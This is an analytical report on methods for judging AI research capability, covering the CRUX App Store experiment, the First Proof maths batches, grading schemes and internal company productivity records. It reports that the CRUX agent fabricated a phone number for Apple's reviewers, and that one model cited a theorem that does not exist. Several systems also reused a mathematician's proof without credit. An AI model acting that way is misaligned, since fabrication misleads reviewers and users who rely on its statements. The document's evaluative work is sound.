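Nobody can count interventions after a project has ended if people did not write them down at the time. A team that wants its project to serve as evidence therefore has to make most of its decisions before the run starts. A reasonable procedure has seven steps:

1. State the claim. Write down in advance what the project should show, and what result would count as failure.
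2. Fix the interventions. Decide what help people may give, and record when, why and how they give it.
3. Do dry runs. Use them to find faults in the scaffold before the real attempt.
4. Log everything, including the agent's actions and any messages that people send it.
5. Count the costs and the attempts, including set-up time and abandoned runs.
6. Have outsiders grade the result, preferably without knowing which system produced it.
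7. Release the logs, so that other people can look for what the team missed.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten projects and ran one of their own, and they recommend most of these steps. Outside graders matter most when no clear event, such as a shop accepting a product, settles whether the project succeeded.

The first step, naming the finding in advance, guards against picking out a lucky result, which an honest team can do without noticing. Suppose a team would be glad to announce any of five findings, and each has an independent 20% chance of turning up by luck. The chance that at least one turns up is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If the team had named one finding in advance, the chance of that finding turning up by luck would have been only 20%.

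Following some of the steps does not make up for skipping others. OpenAI gave the number of problems attempted for its 722 mathematics manuscripts. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts used and a compressed summary of the model's attempts. Readers therefore can't see how the model reached most of the results.

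### An iPhone app and Apple's review

CRUX, short for Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations, is a group of 17 researchers from universities, government, civil society and industry. In its first experiment, in 2026, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it on Apple's App Store. Other researchers had already tested coding thoroughly, so the team was more interested in everything else a developer has to do: obtain signing certificates, host a privacy policy, fill in Apple's questionnaires and satisfy reviewers the developer does not control. The agent would succeed if the app appeared in the store, and the team would also count how often people had to step in.

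The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had wide permissions on a virtual Mac, along with email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. Setting this up took about eight person-hours and $50 in model fees. The team then did two dry runs, which exposed bugs in the scaffold. Neither dry run involved Apple's submission process, so the full run was the agent's first attempt at the part of the task being tested. If the agent had submitted apps to Apple during the dry runs and failed both times, those failures would have had to be counted in its success rate.

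The team told the agent about the evaluation and explained that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. Models increasingly recognise tests anyway. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this matters less when testing capability than when testing good behaviour, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, whether or not it knew about the test.

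The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times:

| What people did | Why | Did the team consider it avoidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Dealt with two-factor authentication | Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs | No |
| Logged in to the developer account | Apple's requirements | No |
| Restarted OpenClaw | It had crashed | No |
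| Approved the app's release | App Store policy | No |
| Reminded the agent of login details it already had | The agent could not find them | Yes |

Because the team described each intervention, readers can count them again by their own criteria. Someone asking whether the model can handle the paperwork might accept the team's figure of one, while someone who wants to leave the whole system unattended would also count the crash. The description also shows that the avoidable intervention contributed little. A team member suggested reusing the login details, but the agent did not try to sign in with them and recovered by finding a key it needed still stored in a hidden folder.

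The agent's worst error was making up a phone number for Apple's reviewers. Counting interventions did not reveal this error because the agent had not asked anyone for help. The team found it only in a later round of log review. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that telling the agent about the evaluation may have encouraged it to use a fictional number. They now recommend also monitoring the agent during the run, perhaps with a second agent that flags anything odd. The finished app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and one of its store screenshots had formatting errors.

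The whole run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only about $25. Nearly all the rest was spent on checking the app's status while waiting, which the team had set the agent to do every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual thirty, or about 2,900 times in ten days. Partway through, the agent began using subagents and shorter memory files without being told to, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400. A spammer planning thousands of apps would pay for the set-up only once and could check far less often, so the cost per app would be closer to $25 than to $1,000. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing.

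### Limits that the CRUX team lists

Kapoor and colleagues give six limits of open-world evaluations:

- Other researchers can't easily reproduce them, and no standard version exists.
- They are a poor way to compare agents.
- Judging the work may take an expert a long time.
- Nobody can be sure of finding everything important in the logs.
- Human help blurs the line between what the agent did and what people did.
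- The environment changes. An agent with internet access may look up an answer, and later agents can find more answers than earlier ones could.

The third limit hardly affected the app, because Apple decided whether to accept it. But Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the team learned nothing about how the agent would have handled a rejection. Releasing the logs lets other people check the result, but it also changes the environment by giving future agents a worked example of how to get an app through Apple's review. If a later model does better, the released logs could be part of the reason.

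### Later CRUX results

CRUX also ran the shadow evaluations, in which researchers graded AI-written papers on the researchers' own unpublished questions. Infobae's *Un estudio demostró que la IA no está lista para reemplazar* (2026) gives the two subjects as the structure and controllability of the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when the character of the data reaching a tabular model has changed.

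The reviewers' reasons for rejecting both papers are more informative than the scores. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute found the methods strange and thought the results looked like the product of decisions made after the fact. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

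The fixed conditions also make it easier to interpret why the agents spent less than half their budget. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents could see how much they had spent, the team had encouraged them to use the money, and both stopped with hours left. Without a record of those instructions, a reader might have guessed that the agents were trying to save their users money.

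### Repeating a run without the help

The most direct way to find out what an intervention contributed is to repeat the run without it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes two such runs with Pharos, a harness for mathematics that uses GPT-6 Astra. The task was to find an algebraic proof of a known criterion in geometry, which yields a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture. Mathematicians had first tried GPT-6 Astra Pro through its ordinary web page and failed, even after many rounds of guidance. Pharos found a proof without human intervention in 19 hours and 57 minutes. With hints from experts at the start, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes.

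The hints seem to have saved about 42% of the time, although with only one run of each kind, the difference could be luck. More importantly, the run without hints shows that Pharos did not need them during the run. If the team had published only the faster run, readers could reasonably have credited the experts with the proof. The logs record 273 intermediate facts that Pharos established. Only four of them appear in the final proof, so it shows very little of the work that produced it.

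### Interaction cards

Running a project a second time is often too expensive, and few readers will read a full log. Feng and colleagues propose a short summary called a human-AI interaction card. It lists the important exchanges in order, records whether a person or a model contributed each one, and links to the raw prompts and outputs.

Their card for the eigenweights paper is the simplest. A person asked Aletheia to compute these constants for one family of groups, called type A, and its solution was fully correct. The person then asked it to do type C, and later type D, and Aletheia adapted the same tools and was correct both times. According to the card for the paper on independence polynomials, Gemini Deep Think solved an initial problem, Aletheia outlined an approach to a harder one, and people worked out the details and devised simpler proofs. A reader can quickly tell from the cards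 that Aletheia did far more of the work on the first paper.

Feng and colleagues also propose grades, partly inspired by the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. One axis gives the degree of autonomy. H means that people produced the core mathematics, C that people and AI both contributed something essential, and A that AI produced the core. The other axis runs from 0, for negligible novelty, to 4, for a landmark of generational importance. They grade their own results as follows:

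| Mathematical significance | H: mainly human | C: collaboration | A: essentially autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: negligible novelty | | | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1: minor novelty | | | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2: publishable | Arithmetic volumes; speed limits for decision-making algorithms | Independence polynomials; generalisation of problem 1051 | Eigenweights |
| 3: major advance | | | |
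| 4: landmark | | | |

The eigenweights paper is therefore A2. Separating the axes prevents the common mistake of assuming that an open problem was important because AI solved it by itself. Four of the five autonomous results in the grid fall below the standard of a research paper.

### Objections to grading one's own work

Google DeepMind benefits from high grades, and its own researchers assigned them. The researchers were not obviously generous, since they put three solutions to Erdős problems in the lowest row. But they also acknowledge that mathematicians may have reason to overstate AI's part in their work, because it brings publicity. Significance is hard to check because only experts in the particular field can judge it.

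The word "autonomous" can also cover different amounts of human work. Feng and colleagues give the eigenweights paper an A even though people posed the questions and wrote the final text. *Bolzano* (2026), which describes another mathematics system, applies the same scale and counts five results as essentially autonomous. Its grades cover only how the argument arose after people had prepared the problem. So two results can both earn an A even if one began with a raw question and the other with a carefully prepared one.

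The categories are also coarse. Level 2 ranges from very minor papers to extremely influential ones, and Feng and colleagues warn the public not to take A2 to mean that AI has reached the level of human mathematicians. Grades can go out of date. The text of their paper still grades Erdős problem 935 as A0, although they had already reclassified that solution as a rediscovery and left it out of the grid.

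Neither the card nor the grade includes the number of similar problems attempted, which is the most serious gap for a reader estimating capability. Feng and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the eigenweights result came from a wider effort to test models on research problems, and that the models made no autonomous progress on most of those problems. Someone who saw only the card would see three questions and three correct answers. Adding a line with the number of problems attempted would fix this with almost no effort.

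### First Proof's open invitation

First Proof began as a challenge in which entrants ran and described their own systems, and later became a test that its organisers control. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten problems from their own research, each with an unpublished proof of at most five pages. Anyone could try the problems for about a week before the solutions came out. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes this batch as an informal experiment in which the organisers neither enforced rules nor graded the answers.

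OpenAI tried all ten problems with a model that it was still training. It first thought that six of its proofs were probably correct, then withdrew that judgment on one. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company disclosed several kinds of human involvement:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
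- They passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT to check and format it.
- For some problems they published the best of a few attempts, as judged by people.

The model also changed during the test. It could already solve two of the problems when the challenge began and solved others as training continued, so "the model solved five" combines the results of several versions. OpenAI added an appendix of prompts, but they were examples meant to simulate what staff had typed, so they can't show where an idea came from. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

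Google DeepMind kept Aletheia's attempts cleaner. Its researchers pasted in the problems unchanged and used a filtering prompt that they had fixed beforehand. They ran Aletheia twice, with different base models. Both runs produced answers to the same six problems and nothing for the other four, but the answers differed in quality:

| Problem | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
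| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |

Taking the better answer to each problem gives a score of six, although neither run scored more than five. Someone with an unsolved problem and no expert to compare the two answers could not count on getting the better one. Feng and colleagues report both runs, so readers can undo the selection and aren't misled. OpenAI's readers can't do this, because the company did not say how many attempts it meant by "a few".

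Aletheia scored six on the first batch and OpenAI's model scored five, but this doesn't show that Aletheia was better, because staff helped only one of the systems, each company chose among a different number of attempts, and no common panel graded both systems' answers. The results do show that AI could solve more of these problems than the best public models had, since GPT-5.2 Pro had solved only two when the organisers tested it.

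### The second batch

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves. Each system was software that called publicly available models. It received ten new problems, had 24 hours to answer them and could get no further input from anyone. Its developers had to let First Proof publish the code, outputs and logs.

Contributors supplied a proof of at most eight pages with each problem and promised not to discuss the problems with AI systems that might keep the data. An expert refereed each human solution. The contributors then tried the problems on several models with a 30-minute limit, and the organisers discarded two problems that were too close to published results. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten.

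Thirty mathematicians refereed the answers, which carried animal names such as Ocelot and Badger to hide which system had written them. Only the editors, who issued the final verdicts, could match the names to the systems. Two or three referees read each answer and rated it essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or a reject. The first two of these verdicts counted as passes. An error counted as minor only if a referee was so confident an expert could fix it that the correction would need no further review.

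Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer, but no single system solved seven. The editors' decisions and the recorded costs give these totals:

| System | Main model | Passing answers | Cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 | $23 |
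| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

Three of the systems used mainly the same model, so the table also gives some evidence about scaffolds. UCLA's harness cost 41 times as much as asking ChatGPT 5.5 Pro once per problem, and it passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil solved two problems that the plain model missed, one of them by a new method that impressed the referees. It lost another problem because OpenAI's service kept returning errors. The organisers think it would probably have solved that one, which may be why *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best score as six or seven. Timeouts also corrupted parts of Momus's run, so its single pass is weak evidence about Gemini.

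These scores don't measure the share of research problems that AI can solve. Discarding problems that were too easy made the set harder than a random sample of short research problems, while limiting proof length made it easier than mathematical research as a whole. Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

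### Correct answers with missing credit

Before the test, each contributor wrote a statement about what was new in the solution and how hard it was. The second problem, from the mathematician Richard Schwartz, shows how useful this was. Schwartz had recently solved a famous question about how short and wide a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. He posed a variation on it and predicted that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant and adapt its arguments to the new setting.

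Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating his proof. One followed his paper line by line in places and reused his labels. Two never cited the paper, and the third cited it only as background to another part of the argument. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a human submission like this would have been flagged for plagiarism. The answers still passed because the organisers had told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its citations.

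These answers support only the narrower claim that the systems could find or remember a relevant argument and adapt it correctly. Without Schwartz's prediction and his knowledge of his own paper, a reader might have mistaken the answers for original solutions to a problem descended from one that had stayed open for nearly 50 years.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also gave a false citation on the fourth problem. It attributed a theorem that matched what it had to prove to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but the paper contains no such theorem. Relying on that theorem made the proof trivial, and all three referees rejected it. More generally, referees complained that the systems explained routine steps in great detail and hurried past the hard ones, which makes an answer look more complete than it is to anyone who checks only part of it.

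### The third batch

The third batch followed in October 2026, with ten more problems whose proofs ran to at most 12 pages. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a correct proof could no longer make up for a missing citation. The organisers also introduced negative scores. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the correctness scale as −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct and 0 for submitting nothing. If a right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, answering would raise a system's expected score only when its chance of being right was above one half. This rewards a system that can detect its own failures and withhold those answers, which is useful to the mathematicians who have to read the submissions.

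The results, with base models from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), were:

| System | Base model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, whose weights are public | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Siege declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. MerLean uses GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than that model did alone, so a harness can do worse than the model inside it. ProofCouncil outscored GPT-6 Astra, possibly in part because it calls models from other companies.

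First Proof (2026) reported costs of $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra, or about $210 and $5 per correct answer. Referees found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's answers and in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten. A reader who wanted publishable work would therefore give GPT-6 Astra a lower mark than the seven it earned for correct answers.

First Proof also reported that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model had each gained two problems since the second batch. For ProofCouncil, this appears to count the answer it lost to technical errors in June as a success. The gains also reflect both better models and a different set of problems. Ten problems is a small sample. By the Wilson formula, a score of seven is compatible with a true success rate of about 40% to 89%, and a score of nine with a rate of about 60% to 98%. Luck could explain the difference between nine and seven,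 but the difference between nine and zero is far too large for that.

First Proof publishes its solutions, so each batch can be a clean test only once. The team behind a harness called Ansatz also ran it on the third batch, offline and without giving it the intended answers. But a language model graded the results by comparing the final statements with the published answers, without reviewing the proofs. A high score from that grading would be much weaker evidence than one from First Proof's referees.

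### Fixed budgets and rebuilt programs

Other tests set conditions so strict that a computer can grade the results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

An accounting mistake shows why it helps to set rules in advance. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the harness calculated the model's spending at another model's rates. The real prices were about twice as high, which gave the model a larger budget than intended. It used the extra money to disprove a third conjecture, at a true cost of $405. The researchers reported this success separately from the main score. Including it would have raised the score only from 3% to 4%, but a team without a written limit would have had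 no reason to exclude it. The model's failures needed no correction, because an attempt that failed with more money would also have failed with less.

MirrorCode, by Adamczewski and colleagues, tests agents on software under fixed conditions. The agents have to reimplement large existing programs, as Kapoor and colleagues note in their survey. A tester can grade a copy by giving it and the original the same input and comparing what they do. This makes it practical to grade many attempts, whereas First Proof needed 30 mathematicians to judge 39 answers.

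Fixed conditions also rule out the kind of help Carlini gave while building the C compiler, when his agents got stuck on the Linux kernel and he wrote a new test that let them continue. In a controlled rebuilding task, an agent that gets stuck fails, and the failed run is counted among the attempts. Such a task therefore gives better evidence of how reliable and autonomous a system is, while the compiler gives better evidence of how much an expert can get from it. Neither is much evidence of an ability to design new software, because people have already decided what the program should do. The code of a well-known program may also be in the training data, as documentation for Next.js was.

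### What control costs

Stricter rules keep some systems out. OpenAI's February model would not have qualified for the second batch, because the public could not use it. Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* notes that Google's Aletheia and the full, unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos were also missing. The second batch was therefore a good test of what mathematicians could use at the time, but it could not show the most AI could do. Anthropic's entry in the third batch suggests companies will accept the conditions for some of their products, though that entry used a released model.

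Controlling the conditions of a test also limits which tasks it can include. First Proof needs problems that someone has already solved, with proofs short enough for referees to read in a couple of days. It gives each system only 24 hours, while OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations took 88 hours. The ban on further input excludes conversation, which is how most mathematicians use AI. A system that often needs one correction from an expert could score zero even if it would be very valuable to mathematicians.

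A less expensive arrangement allows a wider range of systems but gives up some control. For a community experiment in June and July 2026, First Proof planned to release a few extra problems that anyone could try with any system. It asked participants for a complete transcript of their exchanges with the AI and a record of the resources they used, but did not plan to verify either. Such records would have answered most of the questions about OpenAI's February entry, if readers trusted them.

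Neither arrangement measures whether AI can choose good questions. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding interesting conjectures and useful definitions at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do this. People also supplied the question in the shadow evaluations and chose the app for CRUX's first experiment. One possible test is to mix questions posed by AI with mathematicians' own and have experts rank them without knowing who wrote which. But experts can judge only whether a question looks promising, and finding out whether it was worth asking may take years of work.

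## Reading work records from inside AI companies

AI companies have far more evidence about their models than a test of ten problems, because their own researchers hand work to agents all day and software records it. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per researcher each day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on a Russian technology site. Such records include the failures that a showcased compiler or proof leaves out. The researchers also chose the tasks because they needed them done, not to impress anyone.

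Companies use these records mainly to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research, which a single artefact can't show, however good it is.

### Work evidence in Anthropic's safety decisions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires safeguards that depend on what the company's models can do. *Autonomy Threat Models* summarises part of the system card (a company's published account of its tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. One danger it describes is AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large teams of top researchers. Models might then improve faster than people could learn to control them.

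Benchmarks no longer help much in deciding whether a model is close to this point. According to a post that wunan shared on the forum LessWrong, all the AI-research tests in an earlier Anthropic card were close to saturation, meaning the model passed nearly everything. If one model scores 94% and the next scores 97%, the new one could be slightly or vastly better, because the test has no harder tasks to separate them.

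In spring 2026, Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under a new version of its policy. According to *Section 2*, another part of the same summary, that version relies less on thresholds that a test can rule in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk. One piece of evidence was the model's attempt at an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model tested hypotheses and fixed its own errors but did not rediscover the final insight. It had little time, so the result was a lower bound on its ability, though the problem may also have been unusually easy to check.

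Anthropic also surveyed its staff. gentic.news reports that 130 research staff answered in March 2026, and that the median respondent estimated producing about four times their usual output with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, had also used a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed that report's section on automated research and found that the survey gave little evidence and that the report did not support its conclusion.

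By August, Anthropic's risk report included a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for the later Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model called Model 2. Because Mythos 5 scored lower than the earlier Mythos Preview, it is risky to infer a trend from any two models.

The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, relied more on the company's overall rate of progress. Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into one index and compares its recent growth with its earlier growth. It estimated that progress had become 1.88 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The threshold is a doubling, and Anthropic stated that it did not believe its use of the model was doubling the pace of its research. thezvi objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that 32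 of 100 refits of the trend reached 2 or more, so the company could not rule out a doubling.

Anthropic's wording is partly defensible because the 1.88 covers acceleration from every cause. METR estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On that figure, the factor from AI alone would be about 1 + 0.8 × 0.88, or 1.7, and even the top of the interval would give only about 2.0. But METR considers the 80% very uncertain, so this doesn't justify much confidence either. The day after the release, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold after all. The policy applies when the company "observes or expects" enough acceleration, and Anthropic now expected that much from future models.

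### Why the share of code written by AI says little

Companies often publish a simpler figure, the share of their code that AI writes. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. The Decoder adds that engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but says the real productivity gain is unclear.

An AI's share of code measures how much of the text it wrote, but research depends on decisions that may take very little text. Suppose an engineer and an AI each write 1,000 lines, so the AI's share is 50%. If the AI then adds 8,000 lines of tests, its share rises to 90%, although the engineer has written as much as before and may have made every design decision. The share can also rise because people start asking for code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

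Anthropic's published figures are compatible with engineers writing more code by hand than they used to, or somewhat less. If total output is eight times as high and people write 20% of it, they write 1.6 times as much code by hand as they did when they wrote nearly all of it. If their share is 10%, they write 0.8 times as much.

The eightfold increase in code can't be an eightfold increase in research either, unless coding used to take up almost all of a researcher's time. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to work out what it implies, in a personal analysis with which some colleagues disagree. The basic constraint is easy to derive. If coding took up a fraction *f* of the work and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

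1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. With *f* at one half and *s* at 8, the result is about 1.8, and even instant coding would only double the speed. If every project still needed the same amount of code, code output would rise no faster than the number of finished projects, so eight times as much code would require *f* to have been at least seven eighths. It is more plausible that researchers now produce much more code per project. Some of it will be useful, such as extra experiments, and some will be waste.

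As Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

Some measures come closer to showing who directs the work. Anthropic compared models with its researchers at choosing the next step in research sessions. gentic.news reports that the best model's choice beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. A critic's list in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes another of the company's figures, that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, which is far below 80%. Both measures depend on someone's judgement of what counts as a better step or as leading.

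OpenAI asked researchers who had the main ideas behind its recent models, which can't be inferred from the share of code that AI wrote. Those working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea in GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

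### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Looking only at the share of code written by AI could lead a reader to underestimate how much work engineers still do.

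The company found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed an above-trend score for the model Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. This is evidence that AI can write most of a company's code without any visible change in how fast its models improve.

In an interview that appeared on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

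The remark and the October report may both be right. Several weeks separate them, so Kavukcuoglu may have had newer models in mind. AI could also have contributed a great deal while the trend stayed steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed because improvements were getting harder to find. But the report deserves more weight on whether progress had sped up by October, because it gives a measured trend, while "a major factor" is a broad description from someone with a product to promote. The report can't settle how much AI contributed, because a steady trend doesn't show what would have happened without AI.

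### What OpenAI counts as unaided work

OpenAI measures success task by task. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These are rates for work done without human intervention, and they vary widely by type of task:

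| Task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run and serve models | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run has a clear task, and the problems it looks for are well defined. Code for serving models has to fit into large existing systems and keep working there, which may explain the lower rate.

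*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier report covering January to July, describes how OpenAI judged success. An AI agent decided whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped tasks by how long they would probably take a person, and recorded whether anyone intervened. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so counting only unaided successes is a much stricter standard than counting every success. Even the unaided successes had some human help, since a researcher chose and described the task before the run.

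The classifier could also miss mistakes. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that assignments that look complete can contain errors that need substantial correction. If a researcher finds one of these errors a week later, the original session may still look like a success.

The September analysis left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which can change the success rate considerably. Suppose 32 out of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 38 clearly failed and 30 were uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 32 out of 70, or 46%. The true rate could be anything from 32%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. Publishing the number of uncertain tasks would let readers work out this range.

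OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents. The rates in the table show how strong this effect could be. If 10% of a group's tasks were monitoring and 90% were serving code, agents would complete about 30% of all its tasks. If the mix became 40% monitoring and 60% serving code, they would complete about 47%, even without improving at either job. The same kind of selection makes published proofs hard to interpret, but here it may happen simply because researchers learn what their tools are good at.

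The mix can also shift toward harder tasks, which lowers the success rate. The September report found that researchers were handing over longer and more high-level tasks. OpenAI could remove much of the uncertainty by calculating every month's rate for the same fixed mix of tasks. A better check would be to give March's tasks to October's agents, though this would work only for tasks whose software and data the company could restore to their original state.

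Some of OpenAI's other records depend less on a classifier. Researchers posted less often in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical help. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting noticed fewer people coming, and one stopped holding sessions so it could work on other improvements. People had evidently found another source of answers they were willing to use. This is good evidence that the agents help with troubleshooting, but it doesn't show how much faster the research went.

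### The missing comparison

Measuring how much AI speeds up a group of researchers requires comparing what they produce with AI to what they would have produced without it. Work records do not contain this counterfactual. An agent may complete a four-hour task that its user would have finished in one hour or sensibly skipped.

Companies often ask staff to estimate how much more productive AI makes them. By October 2026, people at Anthropic who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR, which examined the company's data that autumn, called these informal polls very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and one person's gain doesn't translate into the same gain for the company. The benchmark index suggested a speed-up of 1.9 times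 over the same period.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of the team's people or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team with AI and 60% of its staff would do as well as the full team without AI, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.7. The staff were still guessing about a hypothetical trade, but having to decide what to give up may make people more careful than asking them for the multiple directly.

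METR's own survey gives another reason for doubt. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 2 in March 2026 and, looking back, by 1.3 in March 2025 (METR, 2026). METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group studied, perhaps because they knew from earlier research how inaccurate people's impressions can be.

That earlier research was a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each of their real tasks to be done with or without AI, so the tasks done without AI show roughly how long the others would have taken without it. Developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards they still believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

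The trial tested tools from early 2025 on projects where the developers already knew almost everything they needed, so its results are weak evidence of what agents can do now. It still shows that experienced people can misjudge even whether AI is saving them time.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February (METR, 2026). Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change. METR still thinks the AI of late 2025 probably sped developers up, and by more than these figures suggest.

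The reason is selection. According to a METR statement reproduced in Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, a growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Others withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who applied. Times also became unreliable for people who ran several agents at once, since it is unclear how to divide an hour among several tasks.

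Withheld tasks alone can hide a large effect. Suppose AI cuts the time for half of a developer's tasks by 60% and makes no difference to the other half. If all the tasks take equally long by hand, AI saves 30% of the total time. But if the developer withholds the half that AI speeds up, the trial will show no saving. Random assignment can't fix this, because the developer chooses which tasks to include before they are assigned.

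The same problem would be worse inside an AI company. In one of OpenAI's polls, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-level human engineer using a 2024 model. Few of them would happily give up AI for a month. A more practical trial would give a new model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the rest. Fewer people would refuse, because everyone would still have some AI. The trial would measure how much the new model adds, but not the total effect of AI, and sharing code between teams would make the difference between them harder to see.

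Without a trial, companies compare the present with their own past. The speed-up of 1.9 in Anthropic's index comes from such a comparison, which assumes that progress without AI would have continued at the earlier rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, an important alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. But it warns that the earlier rate may have been unusually low, and that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to verify, could exaggerate the real improvement.

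### Access and interest

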